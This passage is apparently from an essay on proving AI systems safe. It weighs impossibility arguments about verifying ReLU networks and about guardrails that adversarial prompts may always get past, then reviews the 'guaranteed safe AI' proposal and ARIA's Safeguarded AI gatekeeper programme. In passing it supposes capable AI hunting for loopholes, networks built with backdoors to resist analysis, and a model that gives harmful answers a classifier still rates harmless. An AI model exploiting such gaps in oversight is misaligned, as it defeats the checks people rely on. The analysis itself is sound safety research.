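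The theorem's threshold shrinks as $m$ grows. If the threshold is exactly $2^{-m}$, it is about $10^{-9}$ for $m=30$ but about $10^{-301}$ for $m=1{,}000$. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ for a complex system. Deciding exactly whether the failure rate is above or below a limit remains hard, but a tester who can accept some uncertainty can use sampling instead.

Another of Yao's theorems states that safe ReLU networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training will almost never find one. The exact brake network for the disk assistant gives a counterexample. If we add 1 to its output, the output is at least 11 whenever either score is at least 10. Changing each of its 13 weights and constants by up to 0.001 moves the output by less than 1, so all the resulting networks are safe, and together they fill a small but positive volume. The proof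 does not account for networks that are safe by a margin. Yao's experiment also fits poorly with the theorem, since 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies met the safety threshold. If safe policies had zero volume, random sampling would almost certainly have found none.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case theorems may not describe real systems, and replies that a capable AI will search for loopholes, so developers should expect the worst case. This confuses two kinds of worst case. If a system seeks out dangerous situations, developers have good reason to demand a proof for all inputs, but the system's behaviour doesn't make that proof hard to find. The rough brake's failures are rare, for example, but solving three linear programs is enough to find one. Rare failures and difficult proofs are more likely to occur together if someone designs a network to resist analysis,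 as with cryptographic backdoors.

### A proof about compressing prompts

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that block forbidden requests. Apostol Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument has three steps:

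1. Choose a large number $n$. The guardrails block infinitely many prompts, but there are only finitely many programs of at most $n$ bits. Some blocked prompts are therefore not the output of any program that short.
2. Suppose a checker could prove this about a particular prompt. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and output the prompt.
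3. Apart from some fixed code, the search program only has to contain the number $n$, which takes 20 bits if $n$ is a million. For large enough $n$, the program is much shorter than $n$ bits, but it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove any such statement.

The unprovable statement is about how far one can compress a prompt that the guardrails already block. Vassilev concludes directly from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that is a different claim and needs its own proof. No such proof can work for all guardrails, because a guardrail that blocks every prompt satisfies the theorem's assumptions and nothing evades it. The same is true of one that allows only 100 approved questions with harmless answers.

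Vassilev's version for finite context windows has another weakness. In one of its two cases, the statement the checker fails to prove is false, so failing to prove it is not a limitation of the checker.

NIST draws three recommendations from the proof: keep searching for new adversarial prompts, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This is sensible advice for general chatbots. The evidence for it is the long record of successful attacks and the ambiguity of ordinary language, both of which Vassilev describes. The theorem adds little to that evidence, because it applies to updated guardrails as much as to the old ones. It also gives no reason to abandon proofs for systems that accept only a narrow range of requests.

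### Goals that nobody can specify

Großmann's argument about human values is stronger, because even a verifier with unlimited computing power needs a specification. The paper describes three obstacles to writing one. People disagree about what an AI system should aim for. It is also hard to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. Finally, values change over time, and widely used AI systems may help change them.

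A proof that P = NP would not help us foresee which uses of AI will become harmful or decide which associations count as bias. An AI system might help a pharmaceutical company adjust how two proteins bind, which seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar binding. Even a narrow goal such as removing bias from word associations requires judgement. One method that Großmann discusses removes the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female".

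Some researchers respond that AI should follow principles chosen by a fair process, which doesn't require everyone to share the same values. Großmann considers this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but points out that someone then has to define a fair process.

Yao presents the lack of a specification as a paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but making the system safe would require the complete list. This is a problem for safety goals as broad as the task itself, but not for narrow ones. The rule against unapproved deletions fits in a sentence, even though nobody could write down everything a good assistant should do.

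A developer could replace the missing definition with a trained classifier and require that the classifier rate every answer the model could give as harmless. This specification is precise, but a model would satisfy it even if it gave harmful answers, as long as the classifier rated them all as harmless. A specification for single answers can also miss harm because, as Großmann notes, someone can combine individually safe answers to obtain harmful information.

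### What "guaranteed safe AI" guarantees

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification in the modelled world, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

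The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this idea and directed by Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, for instance when they balance an electricity grid (ARIA, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024).

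In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark points out that a program of about 300 lines of Python can check proofs that may be too complex for humans. This works whenever the system has a proof of manageable length, but it doesn't ensure that such a proof exists.

The guarantee also depends on the world model. Großmann objects that an accurate model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million if the model is accurate, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Without further evidence about what happens in that case, the overall limit is about 1%, and a better proof can't lower it.

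The programme has since dropped a planned project to develop specialised AI for this work, because general models were improving faster than expected, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was by then a formally verified firewall for connections between critical systems, such as those in power grids and water supply.

Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, set out its revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to AI risks. It moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.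 The programme therefore also funds research on helping people write and audit them. How much of this work AI can do still depends on its reliability and alignment, which Ammann lists as an open question.

Dalrymple has since moved to a different approach to alignment. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) reports that he no longer considers global coordination on safe AI use plausible but still regards verified products and proof tools as essential.

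The first two of the six questions show how much the claim has changed. The original aim was to guarantee what advanced AI agents do in the world. The current aim is mainly to verify software, hardware and control systems, often with AI doing the work. There is much better evidence that the current aim is achievable, including Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, but that success doesn't mean a frontier model can be proved harmless.

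### Choosing a system that has a proof

The main reply to the pessimistic papers is that a developer needs a proof for only one system and can choose which one. A hardness theorem about all ReLU networks doesn't prevent a developer from training a hundred networks and deploying one that a verifier can prove safe. The developer can also replace part of the system with ordinary code or put a verified guard around the system.

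The first counter-argument is that training does not select for provability. A programmer who writes a sorting routine usually has a reason to believe it works, and that reason is often the outline of a proof. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, without producing any such reason. The network might be safe only because of millions of numerical coincidences, and the shortest proof of its safety might have to check a huge number of cases.

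No theorem establishes how often trained networks are hard to verify, so the evidence has to come from experiments. So far, complete verifiers solve most competition queries, but networks trained for provable bounds are usually less accurate. If competitors do without proofs, a developer may be unwilling to give up that accuracy.

The second counter-argument is that choosing the system doesn't help if nobody can specify the property to verify. But developers can also choose narrower properties, and some theoretical work supports doing so. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves in a formal model that limited samples from a large range of tasks will under-represent rare but harmful situations. It concludes that oversight should concentrate on the safety-critical parts of a task rather than cover everything evenly.

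However, narrower properties leave out much of what users care about. A proof that the disk assistant never deletes a file without approval is useful, but it is not evidence that the assistant will summarise a medical report correctly.
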